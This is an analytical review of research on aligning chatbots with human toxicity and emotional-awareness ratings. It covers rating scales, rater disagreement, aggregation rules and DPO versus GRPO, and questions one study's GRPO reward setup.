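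To test the theory, the team trained two small reward models on labels they generated from a much larger reward model's scores. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Training labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

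Most of the gain came from adding a third label. On new examples from the same source as the training data, the choice of labels changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The team generated the labels in a way that guaranteed the unbiasedness condition, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's ratings meet it.

Ratings on this scale probably often differ from the share of people who prefer an answer, because the scale measures how strongly each rater prefers it. For example, if everyone slightly prefers an answer without a typing error, 100% of people prefer it, but every rater will say "slightly better", which counts as 0.75.

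Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This would bring the labels closer to the theory, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. That could hide differences between groups, as the question about harm to others seemed to do in DIVE.

### Learning what the steps mean

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid assigning a number to each label in advance. Their model takes the reward difference s = r(A) − r(B) and divides the possible values into intervals, one for each label. The probability of a label is

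P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

Suppose there are five labels, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The model then predicts that 38% of raters will say A is much better, 24% that it is slightly better, 20% that the answers are about the same, and 18% that B is better. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards, so if raters rarely say "much better", it can move that label's threshold so that the label requires a very large difference in reward.

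The team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets in which people had compared answers on a seven-step scale. They compared the threshold method with three others that use hand-picked numbers. One requires a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, another gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss, and the third assigns each label a fixed probability, much like Z. The best version of the threshold method places the thresholds symmetrically, so that "A is much better" requires as large a gap as "B is much better". Averaged over the models and datasets, it beat each of the other methods by 1 to 5 percentage points on RewardBench and on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but it beat all three in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

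These comparisons show that learned thresholds can be better than hand-picked numbers, but not how much training on the strength of preferences helps in the first place. To measure that, Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training in one model. With their method, the number of errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average size of an error (how much higher the model scored the worse answer) fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the number of errors is more useful because rewards have no natural unit, and the method's penalty on large thresholds probably keeps all the reward differences small, including the correct ones.

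The model also learned something about how strong people's preferences were. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and was within one step of it 73% of the time. For models trained with the hand-picked numbers, the best figures were 16% and 49%, even after the team fitted thresholds to those models' rewards.

All these results concern reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues outline a version for DPO but leave its development to future work. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues measured whether a chatbot trained with the richer labels becomes less toxic.

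### When a finer scale doesn't help

A finer scale can make the data worse if raters use the steps differently. If a lenient rater marks one insult "agree" and a strict rater marks an equally toxic one "strongly agree", the five-step scale treats the lenient rater's insult as preferable. On the two-step scale, both insults get the same rating, so they don't add a false preference to the data.

Some of the extra pairs in Ali and colleagues' study probably arose this way, since the two ratings in a pair usually came from different people. Raters received answers at random, so these errors partly cancel out, but they still add noise.

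Differences in how people use the steps matter less when one person compares two answers directly. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved between 25% and 100% of their training labels by one step, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Moving a comparison from "much better" to "better" doesn't change the winner, and the thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift. When answers are rated separately, moving one rating by a step can reverse the winner.

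A scale may also have more steps than the rater can distinguish or the training can use. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), changing the scale used by two model judges from five steps to seven did not improve the score on a medical benchmark, which went from 0.263 to 0.254. *CoRPO* (2025) reports a much larger effect in reinforcement learning, where replacing a reward scale of 0 to 10 with four values (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. The new scale also removed the middle value and added penalties, and either change could have contributed to the gain.

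A developer can also waste the extra detail when combining ratings. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) shows that a common form of averaging reduces each person's feedback to two values when predicting what a population thinks. More sophisticated methods did about as well as averaging with yes-or-no feedback, but their advantage grew as the scale became finer and could be significant even with five steps.

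## What to do when raters disagree

When several people have rated the same answer, a developer needs a rule for turning their ratings into training data. The best rule depends on why the raters disagree. Taking the majority vote improves the data if one of three raters misclicked, but if that rater has different values from the other two, it removes information needed for pluralistic alignment.

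### Errors, ambiguity and differences in values

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) distinguishes noise, which is unwanted variation that hides the right label, from signal, which comes from the nature of the task. Its examples range from objective to subjective. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so a different count is an error. An ambiguous picture may have several defensible descriptions, even with good instructions. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's own experiences and beliefs, so even careful raters can disagree.

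Judging toxicity is like the last example, but not every disagreement about toxicity is meaningful. Kraus and Kroll warn that ratings for even the most subjective tasks contain some errors, and that a developer who keeps every rating also keeps the errors. They also warn against forcing raters to agree. In one case they retell, researchers wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that the raters agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger, which few viewers would have done.

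A single rating doesn't show why raters disagree. Asking the same person again some weeks later would reveal careless errors, and clearer instructions would remove some of the ambiguity. Differences that remained after both steps would more likely reflect values or tastes. Ali and colleagues describe no repeat ratings, so their data can't separate these three causes.

In their data, ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but this figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings, although both mean that the rater considers the answer toxic. Xu and Jurgens note that finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, so a two-point scale would have given a lower figure.

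*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagree about chatbot answers. It uses two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged the same pair of answers. Raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which people had only slight preferences. The team read samples of the disagreements and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. The table shows the main ones.

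| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

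One ambiguous prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's virtues, and the other started behaving like a server. Another prompt, about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, led to a disagreement about values because one answer listed some ways and the other said there were none.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences, not errors. But many of these preferences have little to do with moral values. A rule that keeps all disagreements therefore keeps those about formatting, such as the use of bullet points, as well as those about insults.

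### Five rules applied to one answer

Ali and colleagues compared five aggregation rules in their third experiment. Suppose three people rate whether answer B, the insult about Australian women, is toxic, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table shows what each rule does with two possible sets of ratings.

| Rule | Ratings 4, 4 and 1 | Ratings 5, 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
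| Keep every rating | 4, 4 and 1 | 5, 4 and 2 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest step | 3 | 4 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 5, 4 or 2, at random |
| One rater chosen at random | 4 (two chances in three) or 1 | 5, 4 or 2, at random |
| Full consensus | Answer dropped | Answer dropped |

Averaging the first set gives "neutral", the same result as if all three raters had chosen it, though none did.

In the second set, no step has more than one vote. Ali and colleagues break such ties at random, so majority vote amounts to choosing a rater at random. The same happens whenever an answer has only two raters and they differ. With five steps and about three raters per answer, such ties were probably common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a similar problem in MultiPref, where two experts rate each pair of answers and disagree 50.1% of the time, so the experts' "majority" verdict on about half of the pairs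 depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

The rules also produce different amounts of data. Suppose three other people rate answer A's toxicity 2, 2 and 3 and answer B's 4, 4 and 1, and the developer compares every rating of A with every rating of B. Keeping every rating gives nine comparisons, of which A wins six and B wins three. Averaging and majority vote each give one comparison, which A wins. Choosing a random rater also gives one comparison, but B wins it a third of the time. Requiring full consensus gives no comparisons.

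### The five rules in the study by Ali and colleagues

The team processed the toxicity ratings under each rule, then used them to train the seven models with DPO. The table shows the results beside the amount of data. The numbers of comparisons are estimates based on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for groups of raters.

| Rule | Labels | Possible comparisons | Pooled effect on toxicity |
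|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | about 34,000 | −0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 | about 3,500 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | about 3,500 | −0.158 |
| Random rater | 1,761 | about 3,500 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 | about 80 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority vote. This is the 53% larger reduction reported in the abstract. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement "carries meaningful signal" and that majority vote and full consensus suppress minority perspectives. The experiment doesn't establish this, because keeping every rating also produced three times as many labels as majority vote and perhaps ten times as many comparisons.

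The problem is worst for full consensus. Raters disagreed on 85.3% of answers, so requiring unanimity would keep only about 260 of the 1,761. If both answers in a pair must be unanimous, very few pairs remain, and some of those will be ties. Almost any method would do badly with so little data. The rule also skews the sample towards answers with few raters, because two raters are more likely to agree exactly than four.

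The MMLU scores suggest that the small amount of data isn't the whole explanation. Training on so few pairs should leave a model almost unchanged, but Qwen3-14B's score fell most, by 5.5 points, after training on the consensus data. Ali and colleagues don't report the number of training steps, but if it was the same under every rule, the model would have seen the same few pairs repeatedly, which can damage a model without teaching it much about toxicity.

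Averaging, majority vote and random selection can be compared more fairly, because each produces one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority vote and by 0.083 more than random selection. Averaging is unlikely to have done better by producing more usable pairs, because it pulls labels towards the middle of the scale and so tends to create ties. If three raters each chose independently among the five steps, with every step equally likely, two rounded averages would tie 32% of the time, compared with 20% for two single ratings.

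A better explanation is that an average uses all three ratings. If one rater is unusually strict, or clicks the wrong button, the other two reduce the effect. Majority vote ignores how far apart the ratings are, and often has to choose at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than random selection.

This explanation weakens the argument for preserving disagreement. Averaging achieved 95% of the effect of keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement, since ratings of 4, 4 and 1 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. Averaging also makes sense if each answer has one true level of toxicity, which raters measure with some error. The results do suggest that dissenting ratings contain useful information, because majority vote discards them and averaging doesn't. But the results don't show whether that information reflects different values or just helps to cancel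 out mistakes.

### Comparing rules with equal amounts of data

The random-rater condition is a rough control for dataset size. It uses one rating per answer from the full set, so it has about a third as many ratings but a similar mix of opinions. Its effect was −0.146, compared with −0.158 for majority vote. So with equal numbers of labels, majority vote did slightly better than unprocessed ratings, and the full set's 53% advantage disappeared.

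The control is imperfect because no answer in it has two conflicting ratings, so the model is never trained on the same pair with different winners. A better test would be the one suggested earlier for rating scales, which is to train a model on a random sample of the full set's comparisons, equal in number to the majority-vote comparisons. If this model reduced toxicity by about 0.242, keeping the disagreement would explain the advantage, but if the reduction was closer to 0.15, the number of comparisons would explain it.

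The team could also enlarge the smaller dataset by repeating each majority-vote comparison until it matched the full set in size. Repetition adds no new information about people's opinions, so any gain would come from longer training. For full consensus, the natural control is a random sample of 260 answers with majority-vote labels. The team should train all versions for the same number of steps and draw each sample several times, because a small sample can be unusually good or bad by chance.

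*RA-DPO* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment, although it used DPO to train models to detect sexism, not to write better answers. Six people had labelled each item, and the study compared selected training sets with random ones of the same size. Sets with higher agreement gave a lower training loss but not better results on new examples.

The same study then replaced every label with the vote of one randomly chosen rater. This changed 17% of the labels in the random set and none in a set of unanimous items. The random set's score fell by only 1.7 points with a Llama model and 0.4 with a Qwen model, and the two sets' scores still did not differ significantly. This fits the small gap between majority vote and random selection in the study by Ali and colleagues.

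A unanimity rule, which removes contested examples, may also harm at least some models by more than the loss of data would explain. When the selection preserved the original mix of agreement and disagreement, the Llama model's score rose by 4.0 points, which brought it level with random selection.

Random errors seem to do limited damage until they become very common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) deliberately added errors to preference labels. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Keeping a few careless ratings may therefore do less harm than discarding most of the data to get rid of them.

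### What DPO learns from a split vote

The loss shows what DPO does with conflicting comparisons. Suppose a share v of them favour A and the rest favour B. Let g be how far training has moved the model towards A, relative to the reference model:

g = log[p(A)/q(A)] − log[p(B)/q(B)]

The average loss on these comparisons is

loss = −v log σ(βg) − (1 − v) log σ(−βg)

This has the same form as Liu and colleagues' loss for graded labels, with v in place of Z. Its slope is β × (σ(βg) − v), so it is lowest when σ(βg) = v. Solving for g gives

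g = logit(v) / β, where logit(v) = log[v / (1 − v)]

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves the general version of this result, including the case of a unanimous vote, where the best gap is infinite. The table shows some examples. The last two columns give the factor by which the ideal model's odds of A against B differ from the reference model's.

| Share preferring A | Best gap g | Factor if β = 1 | Factor if β = 0.1 |
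|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.69/β | 2 | 1,024 |
| 3/4 | 1.10/β | 3 | 59,049 |
| 9/10 | 2.20/β | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| All | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Replacing a two-to-one split with a majority label sets v to 1, which removes the finite target. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that this happens for any β.

A finite target can still be extreme. In the Australian example, the untrained model was 55 times as likely to produce the insult B as the polite answer A. Suppose raters favored A by two to one. If training reached its target exactly, β = 0.1 would make A about 19 times as likely as B. With β = 1, as in Ali and colleagues' published formula, B would still be 27 times as likely as A. The same disagreement among raters could therefore lead to a polite model or an abusive one, depending on β, which is set independently of the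 raters.

Neither model reproduces the raters' two-to-one split, because the result also depends on how likely the reference model was to give each answer. Both models also give everyone the same mix of A and B, regardless of which answer each person prefers. Keeping disagreement in the data changes how far DPO moves the model, but it doesn't tailor the model's answers to different people.

When raters are evenly split, training on their preferences doesn't change the model. In *RA-DPO*, training only on ambiguous examples ended with a loss of 0.693 (log 2), the same loss DPO starts with.

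The formula also assumes that the model can reach the best gap for each pair separately. Standard DPO gives each answer one implied reward, so the gaps must be consistent with one another. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and two thirds prefer answer 2 to answer 3. The rewards then imply that 80% prefer answer 1 to answer 3, because the odds of two to one multiply to four to one. If only two thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 3, no set of rewards can match all three results, even though the order of preference is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a larger model doesn't solve this, because each answer still has only one score.

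Some methods put the share v directly into the loss for each pair. The best gap is the same as when the votes are kept separate, but every pair counts equally, however many people judged it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) warns that a model can fit the split accurately and still give a poor answer the highest probability. The paper's alternative makes the update smaller when the vote is close, so a split of 55 to 45 has little influence.

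### Reward models that recognise disagreement

In theory, a reward model trained on every rater's judgment should also leave a smaller gap between the scores of two responses when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on either the majority verdict or every rater's judgment, then having the models score 500 new pairs from each dataset.

The models scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. For example, one model trained on majority verdicts in HelpSteer2 predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 when some raters had strongly preferred one answer and others the other. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for models trained on all the judgments.

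Training on every judgment made the models less confident on all kinds of pairs. With the Bradley–Terry method on MultiPref, the average predicted probability that the favoured answer would win fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

The formula describes the best gap for a pair whose votes are in the training data, so this doesn't contradict it. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people would disagree. A reward model that has learned that people usually prefer longer answers may confidently favour a long answer even when its length is what the raters disagree about.

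Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A more recent method, from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, addresses a weakness in this approach. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers. An even split gives a gap of zero whether everyone finds the answers equally good or half the raters love A and the other half hate it. A variance-aware model gives each answer an average quality m and a spread s, and predicts

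P(A beats B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as σ does. Doubling every m and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how large the spread is.

Fang and colleagues prove that this problem can be solved if we also know how likely each answer is to clear a low bar of quality and how likely it is to clear a high one. The table shows two invented answers, with the bars set at −1 and 1.

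| | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Average m | Spread s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Answer Y | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

Both answers have the same average quality, but people disagree more about Y. More of them find it excellent and more find it bad. Ratings of single answers, such as those Ali and colleagues collected, show this disagreement because each step on the scale is a threshold, and we can count how many raters put an answer at or above it.

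Existing datasets rarely include such ratings, so in their experiments Fang and colleagues instead scored each answer with another reward model or a model judge and checked whether the score cleared each bar. One automatic score can't show whether people would disagree about the answer, so most of that information had to come from the human votes on pairs. The team reports better results than other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and better chatbots after training with PPO. But the evidence for modelling the spread is mixed. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model of this type did about as well as Bradley–Terry.

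A developer who knows which answers are divisive still has to decide whether the chatbot should avoid them, ask the user a question first, or give the answer that most people like.

### Giving some votes more weight

Another approach is to give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. *RE-PO* (2025) does this by estimating each rater's reliability during training. On MultiPref, which has 227 raters in its training data, this raised a Llama model's win rate on a general instruction-following test from 36.7% to 41.1%, after a correction for answer length. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

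These gains are evidence that some disagreement in MultiPref is noise, or at least that ignoring it improves the average result. But a rater who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may have unusual values, and the method can easily treat one as the other. If raters are judging whether a joke about women is offensive, for example, the method could reduce the influence of the people a developer recruited to make the pool more diverse.

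In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to preserve minority views while still learning from clear agreement. Their method turns each judgment into a number with a margin of uncertainty, such as 0.9 for "A is clearly better", 0.7 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. It combines these numbers across raters and then across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to criteria on which raters agree. The result replaces v in the DPO loss, so a narrow preference produces a small gap.

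The team compared the method with ordinary DPO on majority-vote labels, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the results on 200 MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 200 where they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Average distance from 50% on contested pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5% | 8 points | 0.73 |
| DPO with majority vote | 79.5% | 10 points | 0.75 |
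| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 8 points | 0.81 |

FGD-Align's clearest gain was on pairs where raters agreed. On contested pairs, it was about as uncertain as the untrained model, and ordinary DPO was only slightly less uncertain. Giving every pair the same amount of uncertainty lowered accuracy to 74% or less on pairs where raters agreed, so the benefit seems to depend on knowing which pairs raters disagree about.

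That comparison changed both the aggregation rule and the loss. To test the rule alone, the team used standard DPO to train models on labels aggregated by several rules. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority vote, 81.5% with Copeland's method, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins, and 85.5% with FGD-Align's rule. With 200 test pairs, the 7-point lead over majority vote is suggestive but could be partly chance. The raters in this test were also four language models, not people.

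The method probably doesn't preserve minority views among raters. It ranks raters by how close they are to the group's consensus and weights them by rank. With four raters and the published settings, the closest and the farthest each get about 7% of the weight, and the two in the middle get 42% each. A lone dissenter therefore counts for much less than in a simple average, where each rater gets 25%. The test on contested pairs can't detect this, because a model scores well by staying near 50% whether the raters split evenly or three to one.

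Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, studied several ways of combining safety labels from demographically diverse raters. The labels contradicted one another, and none of the existing methods they examined removed the contradictions. Combining the labels also erased differences between groups defined by more than one trait, such as gender and ethnicity together.

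Changing the rule for handling disagreement can help a small group of raters very little. Suppose 10% of raters strongly agree that an answer is toxic, and everyone else strongly disagrees. Majority vote gives the label "strongly disagree". The average is 1.4 on a five-point scale, which rounds to the same label. Keeping every rating preserves the minority's view in the data, but if the votes on a pair of answers also split nine to one, the training target for DPO with β = 0.1 would still be to multiply the odds of the majority's preferred answer by 3.5 billion.

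## GRPO, and why it barely changed the models in the four-part study

The experiments on raters, scales and disagreement all used DPO. In their fourth experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the ratings the same and compared DPO with GRPO, a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models in mathematics. DPO lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.159, and GRPO lowered them by 0.020. There is some reason to think that GRPO never received a usable score for the answers it was supposed to learn from, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the algorithms themselves.

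### From a group of answers to an update

GRPO handles each prompt in five steps.

1. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. These answers are the group.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage.
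5. It makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more probable and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less probable, and it penalises the model for drifting from the reference model.

If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and each update moves the model in the direction that increases

average over all words in the group of [A × log p(word)] − β × KL(p, q)

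Here p is the model being trained, q is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty, as in the objective from which DPO is derived.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about Australian women, and a scorer gives each a reward from 0 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic at all). The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
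|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the premise politely | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.21 |
| Gives a vague generality | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
| Repeats the insult mildly | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
| Repeats the insult at length | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The update makes the top two answers more likely and the bottom two less likely, with the largest changes for the best and worst. Older reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO train a second network to predict how good an answer to each prompt will be. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory.

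If all four answers get a reward of 0.8, the mean is also 0.8, so every difference from it is zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model learns nothing from this group, and the same would happen if all four rewards were 0.0. GRPO can't distinguish a prompt that the model always answers well from one that it always answers with abuse.

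Because advantages are relative, GRPO can also reinforce a bad answer. If the four rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. All four answers are toxic, but the update makes the first two more likely. Rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.0 would produce the same advantages.

### New answers and fixed pairs

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which in this study came from only one of the seven models, while GRPO learns from whatever the model currently writes. If a model has its own way of insulting people, GRPO penalises those insults, and as they become rare they stop appearing in the groups of answers it compares. In theory, this should have favoured GRPO for the other six models.

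The drawback of GRPO is that a person or a program has to score each new answer. DPO needs no more ratings once the raters have finished, but a model trained with GRPO for a thousand steps on groups of eight would write at least 8,000 answers that no rater has seen.

GRPO also differs from DPO in learning from scores rather than pairs. In a group of two answers with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO behaves much like DPO with a single pair. The main difference is that DPO's updates shrink as the model learns the pair, while GRPO's don't. In larger groups, GRPO uses some information that standard DPO ignores about how much better one answer is than another, since an answer far above the average is reinforced more than one just above it.

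Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, point out that GRPO also loses information, because a group of eight answers contains up to 28 comparisons and GRPO reduces them to eight advantages. They added a DPO-style loss on those comparisons and trained three models on school mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, first-attempt accuracy hardly changed on similar problems but rose by between 0.2 and 5.6 percentage points on six other mathematics benchmarks. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so the gain may not carry over to toxicity, where the rewards are less reliable.

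Yari and Koto also describe a bias in versions of GRPO that average over the words of each answer separately. A long bad answer then receives a weaker penalty per word than a short one. The formula in Ali and colleagues' supplement avoids this bias by averaging over all the words in the group, so the bias is unlikely to explain their weak result.

### DPO and GRPO on the same ratings

For this experiment, the team combined the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, kept every rating on the five-step scale, and trained each of the seven models once with DPO and once with GRPO. They also trained versions with DPO on each kind of rating alone. The table shows the pooled effects compared with the untrained models.

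| Training | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity ratings only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional-awareness ratings only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

The −0.146 figure comes from the differences the team reports between the DPO versions. Ali and colleagues write in their abstract that DPO "consistently outperformed" GRPO, and put its effect at roughly eight times GRPO's for toxicity and nearly three times for emotional awareness.

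The ratio for toxicity is not very informative, because GRPO's effect was so close to zero. Its p-value of 0.045 implies a 95% interval from about −0.040 to just below zero, so DPO's effect could be four times as large or hundreds of times as large. The difference of 0.139 is a better summary, and it is too large to be chance. The evidence for emotional awareness is weaker. Applying the team's own formula for comparing two conditions to the reported p-values gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap of 0.055. (That formula probably overstates the uncertainty, so the true value may be smaller.)

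The team used DPO in the other three experiments because it did better than GRPO in this one. Their findings about raters, scales and disagreement therefore apply to DPO, and could differ under an algorithm that learns from scores.

### Training on one dimension or both

DPO lowered toxicity more when it used only the toxicity ratings than when it used both kinds (a difference of 0.084, p = 0.022). The three DPO versions didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues conclude that training on a single dimension has stronger and more interpretable effects.

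For a developer, the toxicity ratings alone look like the better choice. Adding the emotional-awareness ratings produced about 1.6 more emotionally aware answers per hundred, which could easily be chance, and made the reduction in toxicity about a third smaller.

How the team combined the ratings may explain some of this loss. They put the preference pairs for both dimensions into one dataset and trained on it with ordinary DPO, so the same two answers could appear twice with different winners. For example, raters might find a reply that sympathises with a man's anger at his ex-wife and then insults her more emotionally aware than a curt, polite reply, but also more toxic. Of the answers that raters found emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic. Opposite preferences for the same pair partly cancel out, just as they do when raters disagree about a single dimension.

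Training time is another possible explanation. If every version trained for the same number of steps, the combined version saw each toxicity pair about half as often. Its effect would then fall between those of the two single-dimension versions, whose midpoint is −0.195. The measured effect of −0.159 is slightly weaker than that, but the difference could be due to chance. Training on the toxicity pairs alone for half as many steps would show how much of the loss comes from training time.

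Training on emotional-awareness ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.146, which is the most surprising result in the table. That is 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity ratings, although nobody had told the model which answers were toxic. It also equals the reduction from training on one randomly chosen toxicity rating per answer in the experiment on disagreement. A large set of ratings about a related quality thus reduced toxicity as much as a third of the toxicity ratings did.

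Raters who prefer considerate answers will usually prefer polite ones too, which probably accounts for much of this. The control suggested earlier, with randomly chosen winners, would show how much of it, if any, comes from the ratings.

The result also makes GRPO's failure more puzzling, because DPO trained without toxicity ratings lowered toxicity about seven times as much as GRPO trained with them.

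### The missing rewards

The supplement describes the reward in GRPO as a lookup from a human rating.

| Rating | Reward for toxicity | Reward for emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Disagree | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agree | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This works for the 1,761 answers that people rated. But GRPO trains on answers the model has just written, which have no human ratings. Ali and colleagues don't mention a reward model or any other way of rating new answers.

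The team used the GRPO program in TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face. According to the *TRL documentation*, the program computes a reward for each new answer with either a reward model or a reward function, a short piece of code that the developer writes. One example function there rewards answers for containing many different letters, so the reward depends on the text of the new answer.

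A reward function doesn't have to evaluate the new answer. Hugging Face explains that the program passes the function the prompts, the new answers and every other column of the training data. If one of those columns holds a person's rating of the original answer, the function could return the reward that matches that rating and ignore the new answer. The code would still run without an error message.

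Suppose the data contain the prompt about Australian women with answer B, which a rater strongly agreed was toxic. The model writes eight new answers, some polite and some abusive. The function looks up "strongly agree" and returns 0.0 for all eight, so every advantage is zero. The same happens for every other prompt, because a single stored rating determines the reward for every answer in the group.

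In that case the model wouldn't change at all. The penalty for drift can't move it either, because the model starts out identical to the reference model, where the penalty is at its minimum. GRPO's measured effects would then come entirely from small inconsistencies in generating and scoring the test answers.

This explanation is an unconfirmed inference from the published formula. The team may have rated the new answers in a way the paper doesn't describe, for example by having a model judge rate them on the five-step scale. The reward function in the team's AlignCure repository should show whether the explanation is right.

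### What the general-knowledge scores suggest

The MMLU results roughly indicate how much each model changed. The exam does not measure toxicity, but adjusting a model's weights for any purpose usually changes its answers to a few questions. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed after training on both dimensions.

| Model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B-Uncensored | +0.5 | +0.2 |
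| Guanaco-3B-Uncensored | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WizardVicuna-3B | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Deep-Reasoning-Llama-3.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-7B | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Lexi | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B abliterated | +2.2 | +0.2 |

Four of the seven models trained with GRPO got exactly as many of the 1,000 questions right as before, and the other three changed by at most two questions, or 0.2 points. A single unchanged score is weak evidence that a model didn't change, since gains and losses can cancel out. But across the whole study, all seven models trained with GRPO stayed within 0.2 points of the original, compared with only 23 of the 105 versions trained with DPO.

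The GRPO models therefore seem to have changed very little, which is what equal rewards would produce. Several other problems would produce it too:

- The learning rate may have been too low or the training too short. The supplement doesn't give either, or the size of the groups.
- The penalty for drift may have been too strong.
- The model may have written its training answers at temperature 0, as it did in the tests. All the answers in a group would then be identical, and even a perfect scorer would give them equal rewards.

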